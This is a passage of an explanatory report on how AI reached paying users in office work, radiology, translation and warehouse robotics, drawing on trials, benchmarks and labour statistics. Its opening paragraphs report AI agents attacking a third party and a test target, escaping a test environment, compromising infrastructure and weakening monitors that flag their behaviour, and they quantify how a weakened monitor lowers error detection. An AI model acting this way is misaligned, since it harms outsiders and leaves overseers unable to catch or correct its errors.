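If a project accepts such code and releases it, other people install it on their own machines. The maintainer can withdraw the release, but that doesn't recover anything an attacker has already stolen. The institute also replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no part in the test, but the model attacked just as often. Because the safeguards were off, the test can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary office agent would do something similar.

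OpenAI's agents caused damage the same month when they attacked Hugging Face, and they had also compromised OpenAI's own research infrastructure. On 20 July, the company shut down the service it used for training. It restored the service with tighter restrictions and paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. In October, EconoTimes reports, OpenAI disclosed that two of its coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour by AI.

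An agent that can weaken its own monitor can lower the share of errors caught, which the calculation about checks treated as fixed. In the 100-step example, cutting that share from nine in ten to half reduces the success rate from 90% to 61%. The company would also see fewer alarms and might mistake that for an improvement.

Most office tasks have only a few irreversible steps, such as sending a message, making a payment or publishing code. Suppose a task has a hundred steps and two are irreversible, the agent gets each of those two wrong 1% of the time, and an employee who must approve both catches nine errors in ten. The chance of a lasting error then falls from about 2% per task to 0.2%. That may be acceptable for routine letters, but a firm that runs a thousand such tasks a day would still average two lasting errors. Approval also works only if the agent can't reach an irreversible step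 by another route, as OpenAI's agents did when they left their test environment. Approval wouldn't work at all for a car in traffic, because the car does something irreversible every second.

### How much of the gap tolerance explains

How reliable a system has to be before anyone will pay for it depends mostly on how much error the work tolerates. In Karpathy's terms, a 46% success rate is about a quarter of one nine, since −log₁₀(0.54) is 0.27. If a robotaxi service needs six nines and each takes the same amount of work, driving requires more than twenty times as much work on reliability as the research tasks did before agents were useful for them. This ratio is crude because a taxi ride and a three-hour research task are different units, and equal work per nine is only a rule of thumb. But a ratio several times smaller could still explain why agents found paying users so much earlier in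 their development than driverless cars did.

Tolerance for errors doesn't explain how often agents succeed. OpenAI's figures for unaided success don't depend on how easily someone could repair a failure, yet they range from 25% to 79% within one research organisation. A study by He and colleagues also found uneven results. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in parts of the code that the company had started since 2022, but by only 12% in older parts, an increase that could be due to chance. The older code may be riskier to change, and the newer code uses more modern technology, but a likely reason for both patterns is that agents have much better knowledge of some kinds of work than of others.

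Agents arrived in so many kinds of office work at about the same time because they are general. OpenAI's researchers use the same agents to write code, watch training runs and troubleshoot equipment. Users might have tolerated a narrow tool that managed 46% of one such task, but someone would have had to build a separate tool for each task, and many of those tools would never have repaid their cost. An agent can be less reliable when users tolerate errors, and general training makes it cheaper to reach the required reliability across many tasks. Self-driving benefited little from either for most of its history.

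Patel suggested that office agents can also use much larger models than cars, which need small ones because they have to respond so quickly. Karpathy roughly agreed, though he expected office agents to face some limits on speed once very large numbers of people used them.

The record of driverless cars is therefore a poor guide to when agents become useful to people who check their work, but a better guide to when a company can stop checking. An agent working without a reviewer needs more nines of reliability, and for payments or security-critical code the number may be close to what driving requires. Agents could then be a normal part of an occupation for years before any employer could safely let them do the work alone.

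## Radiology: image-reading systems approved one finding at a time

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should "stop training radiologists now". Radiologists are the doctors who interpret X-rays, CT scans and other medical images. He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though according to The New Republic he added that it might take ten.

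Ten years later the United States has about 10% more radiologists, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. Caseloads rose 25% between 2018 and early 2025. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. But the number of radiologists per 100,000 people rose only from 11.1 in 2010 to 11.5 in 2022, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth*.

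In 2025 Hinton clarified that he had been talking only about image analysis. If so, he was partly right, because software soon beat radiologists on some tests of image reading. But if hospitals had followed his advice and stopped taking trainees in 2016, new radiologists would have stopped arriving in about 2021, because training takes five or six years. The country would have lost roughly 1,200 a year and would now be short of another 6,000 radiologists, or about 15% of the workforce.

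### One kind of scan, one finding

To build a typical product, developers collect scans that doctors have labelled as with or without a particular finding, such as bleeding in the brain. They train a network to score how likely the finding is and choose a threshold. In the hospital, the software scores each new scan. If the score is above the threshold, the software marks the suspicious area or moves the scan up the radiologist's list. The radiologist still reads the scan and signs the report.

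The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates this software as a medical device and clears each product for a stated use. Most companies take the 510(k) route, in which they show that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports that 1,376 of 1,430 AI devices used this route. The route favours products that do one familiar thing, because a company can compare a new lung-nodule detector with an existing one.

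The result is a long list of products. RT Medical's *FDA reveals the top 10 radiology AI vendors* counts 1,524 AI devices by the end of March 2026, including 1,164 in radiology. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, put the total at about 1,600 in September. Many of these products don't look for disease. General image-processing software was the most common category in an FDA update that Carey describes in *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update*.

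The many approved products cover only a small part of a radiologist's work. Mousa estimates in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60% of the models but only a minority of scans. Hospitals can buy platforms that run dozens of models together, but the platforms return a list of separate answers instead of one description of the image.

False alarms also add up. If a hospital ran 50 detectors on every scan and each wrongly flagged 2% of healthy patients, a healthy patient's scan would get one false flag on average, and 64% of healthy patients would get at least one if the errors were independent. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, told Imaging Technology News (*Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?*, 2026) that detection software can slow radiologists down because they have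 to work out which flags are real.

### Why accuracy falls at a new hospital

Mousa reports that a model's accuracy can drop by up to 20 percentage points on scans from other hospitals. One reason is that hospitals use different scanners and record data differently. A model can also learn a shortcut. For example, if the sickest patients at one hospital have their X-rays taken in bed with a portable machine, the model may learn to associate that machine's images with pneumonia. The shortcut fails at a hospital that uses portable machines for everyone.

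Training data also tends to consist mostly of cases that doctors already find easy, because developers prefer scans with an undisputed diagnosis and reject blurred or badly angled ones. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding because of the bright streaks they leave in the image. Small tests won't reveal much of this long tail of unusual cases. Among the models from 2024 whose developers reported the number of test sites, 38% had been tested at a single hospital. Waymo, by contrast, tries its cars in each new city before it sells rides there.

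Few products have been properly tested in clinical use. Of 1,357 cleared AI devices, only 34 had links to registered prospective trials, and three had been evaluated for their effect on outcomes such as death or hospital readmission, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026).

An earlier generation of software shows why such trials matter. In 1998, after promising experiments, the FDA approved computer-aided detection for mammograms (breast X-rays). By 2010 American clinics used it on about 74% of mammograms. Mousa describes a study of 430,000 mammograms in which the seven clinics that adopted the software did 20% more biopsies but did not find more cancer.

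Part of the problem was how doctors responded to the software. In a 2004 experiment, specialists who read mammograms with the software's prompts found barely half of the cancers, while a second group who read the same films without prompts found 68%. The gap was widest where the software had missed the cancer, apparently because doctors took the absence of a prompt as reassurance. People who rely on software while checking its work catch far fewer of its mistakes.

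### The Swedish breast-screening trial

The best evidence that newer software can do better comes from MASAI, a trial in southwest Sweden. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of screening. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard practice in Europe.

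In the other group, a product called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists were told to read the image before switching on the marks, which should have reduced their dependence on them, but they could see the risk score from the start.

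Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) later reported the trial's main outcome in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. Interval cancers are those diagnosed between screenings, or within two years of the last one. They include cancers that screening missed and cancers that grew quickly afterwards.

| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
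|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |

In the trial, radiologists using AI did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The result for interval cancers is less certain: the AI group's rate was 0.88 times the control group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. This narrowly met the trial's goal of showing that the rate was no more than 20% higher with AI, but it does not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

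The rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared later. Chance may explain some of this difference. If it doesn't, most of the extra cancers would not have come to light within two years if screening had missed them. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm, and treating those would be a drawback of the system. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest grade of non-invasive cancer, which is reassuring. Among invasive cancers, however, the lowest grade increased most, from 67 in the control group to 100 in the AI group.

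The radiologists were essential to keeping false alarms low. The software labelled 655 mammograms as extra-high risk, and radiologists were supposed to call those women back unless the finding was obviously false. They called back only 39%. If the software had decided alone, about 400 more women would have had to return for tests.

A person still read every mammogram, so the reading workload could not have fallen by much more than half. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* points out that the saving also depends on where a clinic sets the threshold for a second reading. American clinics would save less this way because one radiologist usually reads each mammogram there. The trial used one AI product and one make of X-ray machine, so it can't show how well the software would work elsewhere. But routine programmes give similar results. *Over-detection and over-surveillance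 in breast screening* reports that detection rose from 5.7 to 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in Germany and from 7.0 to 8.2 in Denmark.

### Models that draft the whole report

A more general model would look for anything abnormal, as a radiologist does, and write the report. On Radiology's Last Exam, a set of 50 difficult cases published in September 2025, radiologists diagnosed 83% correctly, trainees 45%, and the best AI model, GPT-5, 30%. About two months later Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 51%, and stronger models have come out since. A test of 50 hard cases can show that general models are improving quickly, but it can't measure how often one would miss something over thousands of routine scans.

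Clearance has moved more slowly. In June 2026 Aidoc announced that the FDA had given its First Read software, which drafts reports on chest X-rays, a "Breakthrough Device" designation (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). The designation can speed up the FDA's review but does not allow Aidoc to sell the software. In August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on how it should assess medical devices that use generative AI. Even if a model has broad training, its maker can market it only for the uses the FDA has cleared, much as a Waymo is allowed only to drive even though it contains a model with general knowledge.

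Some products already write part of the report. Jeff Chang, co-founder of Rad AI, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that his company's software drafts the conclusions and saves radiologists close to an hour a shift. This seller's estimate is similar to the 15% productivity gain from drafted X-ray reports that Langlotz (2025) cites in *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce*.

Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that 48% of radiologists used AI of any kind, and a 2025 survey in which only 19% of those trying or deploying it reported a high degree of success. The radiologist Andrew Moriarity told Issue Number One (2026) that early self-driving cars needed twice as many people as an ordinary car, and that healthcare AI is "much closer to 2010" than to 2026.

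### How much of the job is reading

A common explanation for radiologists' job security is that they spend only about a third of their time reading images. The figure comes from a single study, which Yee (2013) describes in *Radiologists spend only a third of their time reading images*. An observer followed 14 radiologists at three Vancouver hospitals in autumn 2012 and found that reading took 36.4% of their time. Much of the rest went to supervising scans, performing procedures, teaching and talking to other doctors.

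Langlotz combined that study with another and put the share at 66.7%, though his category includes performing imaging exams as well as interpreting them. He also tested a share of 80%, because both studies overrepresented teaching hospitals. Many radiologists now work from home and do little except read images.

If software took over all the reading, each radiologist could handle 1.6 times as many patients by the Vancouver figure, three times as many at 66.7% and five times as many at 80%. Radiologists would still be needed in every case, but at the higher figures there could be far fewer of them unless demand for scans rose enormously.

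Langlotz projects that AI could cut the hours needed for today's work by 33% within five years, with a range of 14% to 49%. Many of his inputs are personal judgements, and he regards the results as the upper end of what is likely, since hospitals won't all adopt the same tools. Most of the projected saving comes from automated report drafting and from letting software clear normal scans without a radiologist. He expects very little saving from tools that only detect or prioritise findings, which are most of what hospitals can buy today.

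He also expects growth in scanning to more than offset the time saved, but that is doubtful in his central case, where radiologists would need 49% more work to fill the same hours. The number of CT, MRI and similar scans nearly doubled over the past decade, or grew about 40% in five years. Radiology Business' *Radiologist shortage will persist into 2055 without counteraction* reports a much lower forecast of 17% to 27% growth over thirty years. Rising employment so far is therefore weak evidence about what will happen once software drafts most reports.

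### What a set of narrow tools leaves undone

Most radiology software resembles Tesla's supervised driving more than Waymo's robotaxis, because a qualified person remains responsible for every case. A company can sell a tool that makes many mistakes because a radiologist can recheck the scan, but the tool saves little labour if the radiologist has to repeat its work.

Law and insurance help keep radiologists reading scans. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Mousa adds that malpractice insurers often refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes alone. The FDA also demands much stronger evidence for autonomous products, including proof that they will reject unsuitable images.

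One product that has met this standard is IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes. It accepts only adults who have not already been diagnosed with such damage, and if the photographs are poor, it stops and refers the patient to a specialist. If a clinic follows the rules, the maker compensates it for the software's errors. This is very close to the arrangement for a robotaxi, which also has a stated domain, a safe way to stop and a company that pays for failures.

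That arrangement is hard to extend to most of radiology because hospitals often can't tell in advance which scans a tool can handle. Waymo can decline a trip based on the address, but a hospital can't tell from a request for a chest scan whether the image will contain something its software has never learned to recognise. If a hundred tools together detected 95% of the abnormalities in chest scans, a radiologist would still have to search every scan for the other 5%. The hospital would save little reading time until it could trust software to declare a scan normal.

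Breast screening is closer to automation because it involves checking standard images for one disease. Langlotz cites studies in which software could have cleared as many as half of screening mammograms without a human reading them. A narrow tool can replace workers when it completes a whole unit of work, such as a taxi ride or a screening result, and someone can pick out the suitable cases beforehand. When each case may require any of hundreds of judgements, narrow tools mostly help the person who still has to make the rest.

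## Translation: from dedicated systems to general language models

Machine translation is a clear example of a narrow AI product losing ground to a general one. The original Google Translate only translated, much as a robotaxi only drives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini can translate and do many other tasks. In recent tests, human judges have mostly scored the best general models above the dedicated services.

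### Three generations of software

Phrase-based systems, which were standard by the late 2000s, relied on counting. Engineers collected parallel text, meaning documents that exist in two languages, such as parliamentary records. Software then counted how often each short phrase in one language matched a phrase in the other. To translate a French sentence *f*, the system searched for the English sentence *e* that maximised

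P(f | e) × P(e).

The first factor, estimated from parallel text, measured how well *e* accounted for the French. The second, estimated from ordinary English text, measured how natural *e* was. These systems handled short phrases well but often garbled long sentences, because they scored each word mainly by the words near it.

In autumn 2016 Google began switching its translation service to a neural network that read the whole sentence before translating it. In Google's own tests with human raters, the network cut errors by an average of 60% on several major language pairs, though the test sentences were simple and isolated. The next year Google researchers introduced the transformer, a new network design, and tested it first on translation. General language models now use the same design, so the technology that overtook dedicated translation systems came from research on translation.

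A general language model learns to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text. Some of that text is bilingual, and the model also learns to translate. Many dedicated translation systems now start from such a model. Qwen (2025), an AI team at the Chinese company Alibaba, built its 92-language translator on its general model Qwen3.

### What broad training adds

To translate "She put the letter in the drawer and locked it" into German, a translator has to choose between *ihn*, which would refer to the letter, and *sie*, which would refer to the drawer. Both are grammatical, and the right choice depends on knowing that people lock drawers. A model trained on a wide range of text is more likely to translate the sentence correctly than one trained only on parallel text.

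The right tone for a translation often depends on information outside the sentence being translated. German speakers choose between the familiar *du* and the formal *Sie*, and the right choice may depend on a relationship described three pages earlier or on what a client wants. Older systems usually translated each sentence separately and had no way to take instructions. General models can use the surrounding text and follow instructions, and the annual translation competition at WMT, the field's main conference, now tests this. *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026) announced that the source texts would come with instructions on how to translate them.

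Broad training was not enough to get tone right, however. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) describes a translator that the AI company Cohere built on its general model Command A+. Human evaluators found that early versions handled tone, formality and idioms poorly. Cohere had to create training data for these, including 512,000 examples of translated idioms.

For languages with little text, a general model can use what it has learned from related languages and from examples in its instructions. *BM25-Augmented Many-Shot Translation for Low-Resource North-Eastern Indian Languages* (2026) describes a system that translates eleven languages without extra training. For each new text, the system uses a keyword search to find similar texts with known translations, then gives them to Gemini 2.5 Flash as examples. It had the best score on 9 of 19 competition tasks by one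 automatic measure and on 11 by another, though its margins were small.

General language models also fail in new ways. A chatbot may refuse to translate an offensive sentence or add remarks of its own. Such failures are common enough that the programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* includes test texts designed to provoke them.

### The WMT rankings

WMT's organisers hire professional annotators to judge the translations. Under their usual method, an annotator marks each error as minor or major, then scores the passage from 0 to 100. The organisers average the scores and use a statistical test to decide which systems differ.

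In 2024 Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was in the top group for nine of eleven language pairs. The other leading system was Tower, a language model that the company Unbabel had tuned for translation. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports human judgements for 16 pairs, and the table shows ten of them.

| From English into | Human translator | Best general model | Best system built or tuned for translation |
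|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 82.1 | 86.9 (Claude 4) | 88.4 (Algharb) |
| Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 90.0 (Algharb) |
| Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 80.2 (Shy-hunyuan-MT) |
| Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 87.1 (Shy-hunyuan-MT) |
| Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 85.7 (Algharb) |
| Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 91.1 (Algharb) |
| Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 72.6 (Wenyiil) |
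| Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 68.3 (Erlendur) |
| Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 (GPT-4.1) | 51.9 (IRB-MT) |
| Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 4.8 (Shy-hunyuan-MT) |

Gemini led the other systems, alone or jointly, in 14 of the 16 pairs, and in ten of those it matched or beat the human translator. The human translations were professional but had not been edited to the standard of a published novel or a sworn document. Annotators also disagreed. Their scores for Chinese had a correlation of only 0.23, so small gaps in that row deserve little weight.

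Specialised systems kept up with general language models in several widely used languages but fell behind in Estonian, Icelandic and Egyptian Arabic. One commercial translation service, which WMT does not name, scored 90.6 to Gemini's 94.2 in Serbian, but 51.8 to 77.6 in Icelandic.

Shy-hunyuan-MT would have won on automatic scores. It ranked first in every language pair but one, probably because its developers had used similar automatic measures as the reward in training. This is a reason to be cautious about the automatic scores on the 2026 test set.

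Some of those scores come from *Hy-MT3* (2026), in which the Chinese company Tencent compares its new translation model with others. Both measures in the table use AI judges. Tencent designed measure A, which uses two judges, one of them an earlier Qwen model.

| System | Kind | WMT26, measure A | WMT26, measure B | 64 less-resourced languages, to and from English, measure A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
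| GPT-6.1 Sol | Large general model | 89.5 | 81.7 | 93.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Large general model | 89.2 | 81.3 | 95.1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Large general model | 87.1 | 79.2 | 94.1 |
| Hy-MT3 (30B) | Small model trained for translation | 85.6 | 81.1 | 92.7 |
| Qwen3.6 (35B) | Small general model | 76.3 | 74.8 | 88.7 |
| Microsoft Translator | Commercial translator | 66.5 | 67.0 | 79.4 |

The large general models beat Tencent's by up to four points on measure A, but on measure B the gap nearly disappears, and Gemini scores lower than Tencent's model. The comparison with the small Qwen model is more informative because it is about the same size as Tencent's. Training for translation gives Tencent's model a lead of six to nine points over Qwen, even though only Qwen could reason before answering.

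Cohere's results support the same conclusion. Its translator scored 83.6 on the WMT26 test, while the general model it was built on scored 76.5. DeepL, a commercial translator, scored 81.4 but did slightly better than Cohere's system on European languages. Cohere's comparison leaves out the strongest closed models, and its lead author helps to organise WMT. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) found that TranslateGemma, a dedicated model from Google, had the best automatic score on 11 of 16 language pairs. Closed general models, however, more often produced the right language when asked for Kazakh, Belarusian or Armenian.

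Specialised training therefore still improves a model of a given size. The largest general models lead mainly because of their scale and breadth. Dedicated models remain attractive to companies that want to translate huge volumes of text cheaply.

### Translators' jobs and pay

The best evidence on employment mostly concerns the older, dedicated systems. In *Lost in Translation*, Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes (2025) compared 695 local labour markets in the United States between 2010 and 2023. Each additional percentage-point rise in the use of Google Translate was associated with growth in translators' employment that was about 0.7 percentage points lower. They estimate that without this rise in use, the country would have gained about 28,000 more translation jobs. Areas that adopted the software quickly may have differed in other ways, so the estimate is less secure than one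 from an experiment. It also describes jobs that were never created rather than mass dismissals.

General language models seem to have affected freelancers faster than dedicated systems did. *Winners and Losers of Generative AI* (Ole Teutloff and colleagues, 2025) analysed over three million job posts on a freelancing platform from 2021 to 2023. After ChatGPT's release, demand for skills it could replace, such as writing and translation, fell 20% to 50% below the earlier trend. Jobs lasting one to three weeks declined most. In a January 2024 survey by Britain's Society of Authors, 36% of translators said they had lost work to generative AI, and 43% said it had reduced their income. People who had lost work may have been more likely to respond, which would inflate these figures.

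Official US figures suggest less disruption. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put median pay for interpreters and translators at about $59,000 in May 2024 and projected employment growth of about 2% over the following decade. But these figures combine interpreters with translators, whom AI affects differently, and the pay survey leaves out the self-employed, who do much of the translation.

Pay can also fall while a translator stays busy. Agencies increasingly send translators machine translations to correct, which is called post-editing, at a lower rate per word. If post-editing pays 60% as much per word and takes 80% as long, hourly income drops by a quarter.

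### What people still check

Cohere also had people check the output of one strong system, slightly weaker than its own new one, for major errors. They found at least one in 24% of passages from the 2026 WMT test and in 15.8% of those from the easier 2024 test. If errors were independent, a document of ten passages as hard as the 2026 ones would have a 6% chance of containing no major error. On 5,000 samples of real-world text, Tencent's previous model left something out or added something in 21.2% of translations. Its new model cut that share by 74%, to about 5.5%.

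Translation errors that a traveller reading restaurant reviews can tolerate may seriously harm a patient. Elaine Khoong and colleagues (2019) ran 100 sets of emergency-department discharge instructions through Google Translate. About 2% of the Spanish sentences and 8% of the Chinese ones contained errors that could have caused significant harm. Newer models would do better, but patients often can't tell which sentence is wrong. In 2024 the US health department issued a rule that requires a qualified human translator to review machine translations of critical medical texts. In many countries, courts and immigration offices also ask for a certified translation, for which a named person takes responsibility.

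Elsewhere, companies are automating the checking as well. Booking.com uses AI to check AI translations, according to Machine Translate's *The machine translation newsletter* (2026). But human correction still seems to add quality. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) reports an automatic ranking of WMT26 entries in which machine translations corrected by people placed above translations people wrote from scratch. The paper cautions that an AI judge may simply score wording higher when it stays close to the original.

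Interpreting is harder to automate because it happens live. Speech was the hardest material at WMT25, probably because transcription errors carried over into the translation. A court interpreter has seconds to respond, and mishearing a witness's "didn't" can affect a verdict before anyone corrects the mistake. Driving is similar in that respect, though an interpreter can ask the witness to repeat the answer.

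### Generality, cheap errors or plentiful text?

Most uses of translation can tolerate mistakes, which is enough to explain why machine translation spread early. By April 2016, months before its switch to neural networks, Google was translating more than 100 billion words a day. Erik Brynjolfsson, Xiang Hui and Meng Liu (2019), in *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?*, studied eBay's introduction of its own translation system in 2014. They compared American sales to the affected countries with sales elsewhere and found that the system raised exports by 10.9%. These systems were narrow and often made mistakes, but people still found them useful. A robotaxi service that made major errors on even 1% of trips could not have opened to the public.

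Cheap errors can't explain why general models later overtook dedicated ones, because both served equally forgiving users. Plentiful text explains more of it. Translation begins and ends with text, so nearly everything a language model reads is potentially relevant, whereas a driving model needs recordings from cars. Where text is scarce, generality helps much less. Kocmi and colleagues judged the WMT25 translations into Maasai largely unusable, and systems often wrote in Swahili instead. (The human translation scored just as badly and the annotators barely agreed, so the scores themselves may be unreliable.)

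Between those extremes, broad training itself seems to be an advantage. NLLB, a dedicated model that Meta built for 200 languages, scored 24.1 in Icelandic at WMT25, while Gemini scored 77.6. But NLLB was three years older and much smaller, which could account for much of the gap. The comparisons from Tencent and Cohere control for size better, and in both, a broadly trained model improved with further training on translation. A product that only translates can therefore get most of the benefit of broad training.

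General products also had a commercial advantage, since their other uses helped pay for their training and many customers already used a chatbot. Switching took a few seconds and, outside fields such as medicine and law, needed no regulator's approval. A general model that drove better than Waymo's software would still need cars, permits and a safety record before it could carry passengers.

Translation software also has time to compare alternatives. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) had language models produce several versions of each passage and then vote on them in pairs, which worked much better than scoring each version separately. A car in traffic has almost no time for this. The success of general models in translation is therefore good evidence about other work with abundant text, low-stakes mistakes and time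 to revise, but it gives little reason to expect general models to displace specialised driving systems as quickly.

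## Warehouses: robots in buildings designed for them

A warehouse owner can redesign the building around the machines, whereas translation software has to take whatever text a customer sends and a robotaxi has to deal with whatever is on the street. Amazon has used robots this way since it bought a robot maker in 2012, and by October 2026 it had more than a million. Most only carry things. Only several thousand are arms that can pick up a product or package, according to 虎嗅网's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), which draws on an Ars Technica interview with Scott Dresser, a vice president of Amazon's robotics business.

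### Why shelves came first

Amazon paid $775 million for the robot maker Kiva Systems (Fortune, 2025). Kiva was already selling mobile robots called drive units in 2007. Its heavier model went into use at Amazon in 2013, according to *Bellum Longum et Desertum* (Tina, 2026), a blog post by someone who worked on the robots.

A robot called a drive unit slides under a pod (a free-standing set of shelves), lifts it and carries it to a person, who takes out the product a customer ordered. Previously, the person walked through the warehouse to find it. The robots steer by markers on the floor, and people normally stay off that floor while the robots are running.

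Amazon could automate this early because the robot never has to handle the products. Every pod has the same base, whatever is on its shelves, so a drive unit doesn't need to tell a book from a bottle of shampoo. Driving software has to recognise pedestrians and predict what other drivers will do, while Amazon kept both away from its robots. A drive unit that gets stuck can stay where it is until somebody moves it. Fortune (2024) describes a worker steering a stalled one with a joystick.

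Amazon has since relaxed some of these controls. Its newer machines include wheeled haulers that sense and avoid workers, according to an AFP report in Space War. Amazon Science's *Amazon builds first foundation model for multirobot coordination* describes a model that learns to direct robot traffic by predicting where robots will be, and the billions of hours of records Amazon has for that task. Amazon could collect those records because it already had simple robots working on a simple floor.

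### From picking contests to Vulcan

A robot arm has to handle the product itself. One Amazon warehouse can hold more than a million different products, and new ones arrive constantly, so engineers can't describe each one in advance.

In 2015 Amazon began a series of contests for robots that take mixed products from shelves. *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (2016) reports that the best robot picked about 30 items an hour, with a 16% failure rate, while a person picks about 400 an hour. *Team Delft's Robot Winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge 2016* (2016) reports that the 2016 winner picked about 100 an hour. *Vulcan Pick*, by Park, Kulick and colleagues, reports that the 2017 winner spent 30 seconds on each attempt and grasped the product 72% of the time, which works out at about 86 successful picks an hour.

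Amazon first gave robotic arms easier jobs. Its Robin arm uses suction cups to lift packages off a conveyor belt. In a production test that 虎嗅网 describes, the best hand-written strategy succeeded in 92.28% of about 1.16 million picks. A model trained on earlier picks succeeded in 93.73% of a similar number, which reduced the failure rate by nearly a fifth.

Sparrow, which Amazon introduced in 2022, handles individual products. After workers have taken what they need from a storage container, Sparrow packs the leftovers together so that only full containers go back into storage. Dresser said Sparrow now uses foundation models to handle the variety of products, and other companies are trying out general robot models for packing orders.

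Vulcan is a pair of robots, one that stows new products in the fabric pods that drive units carry and one that picks them out. Amazon Science's *How Amazon’s Vulcan robots use touch to plan and execute motions* explains why earlier arms couldn't do this. Products lie in a random mix behind elastic bands, in compartments that open only at the front, so it is nearly impossible to move one without touching others. Vulcan's tools measure force so that the robot can back off before it pushes too hard. One arm hooks the bands aside. On the stowing robot, a second arm uses a metal plank to make room, and small conveyor belts in its gripper then feed the product in.

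Hudson, Hooks and colleagues (2025), in *Stow*, found that in March 2025 the stowing robots handled 224 items an hour, while people on the same floor handled 243. The robots worked at 92% of human speed, compared with under 8% for the best robot in the 2015 contest. This comparison somewhat overstates the progress, because stowing is a different task from the contest's, and people do it more slowly than the roughly 400 items an hour they manage at the contest task. Hudson and colleagues designed the robot to stow 300 items an hour and to handle 80% of products. Amazon says Vulcan can handle about three-quarters of them.

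### How Amazon shrinks the long tail

Much of this performance comes from arranging the work so that the robot faces fewer kinds of problems. Barcodes and numbered compartments let the warehouse's database list what each compartment holds, typically two to eight items, so the picking robot has to tell the right product from a handful of others instead of from millions.

Before a product reaches the stowing robot, a person takes it out of its plastic box, checks it for damage and holds back anything unsuitable, such as liquids. The robot then has up to 32 products waiting and up to 52 compartments in front of it, so it can choose from up to 1,664 pairings. If a product fits nowhere, it can wait for the next pod, whereas a self-driving car has to handle situations as they arise.

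The picking robot has less freedom because the customer has ordered a particular product. But *Algorithm for Robotic Picking in Amazon Fulfillment Centers* (2023) describes how Amazon's software chooses which copy to take from which pod, so in principle it could favour copies that are easy to reach. For now, Amazon instead filters the robot's jobs using photographs of the compartments taken in advance. Software checks that the robot could recognise the product, that nothing blocks it, that there is room to move it and that suction would hold. If any check fails, the job goes to a person.

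The table, calculated from counts by Park and colleagues, shows what happened to the 6,561 requests that passed this filter and reached the picking robot between January and March 2025.

| Outcome | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Robot picked the product | 4,690 | 71.5% |
| Robot tried and failed | 467 | 7.1% |
| Robot found no safe way to try | 1,270 | 19.4% |
| Robot failed to open the bands, or the system broke down | 134 | 2.0% |

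The robot succeeded in 91% of the picks it attempted, but it completed only 71.5% of the requests that passed the filter. Without the filter, it had failed to find a safe plan for more than 60% of requests, so it could attempt fewer than 40%. If the robot did not otherwise improve, the filter must have rejected at least about half of all requests, and the robot completed at most about 36% of the total. Park and colleagues describe a system that handles up to 80% of customer requests, well above these early results.

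When the robot finds no safe plan, the software sends the job to a station where a person picks the item. A drive unit then has to carry the whole pod there, which can add to congestion on the floor. A better filter, or a robot that could pick more products, would prevent some of these trips.

Amazon also plans for Vulcan to do most of the work on the highest and lowest shelves, and for people to handle the middle shelves and the difficult items. Hudson and colleagues estimate that using robots only for the top rows would make human stowers 4.5% faster, because they would no longer need stepladders.

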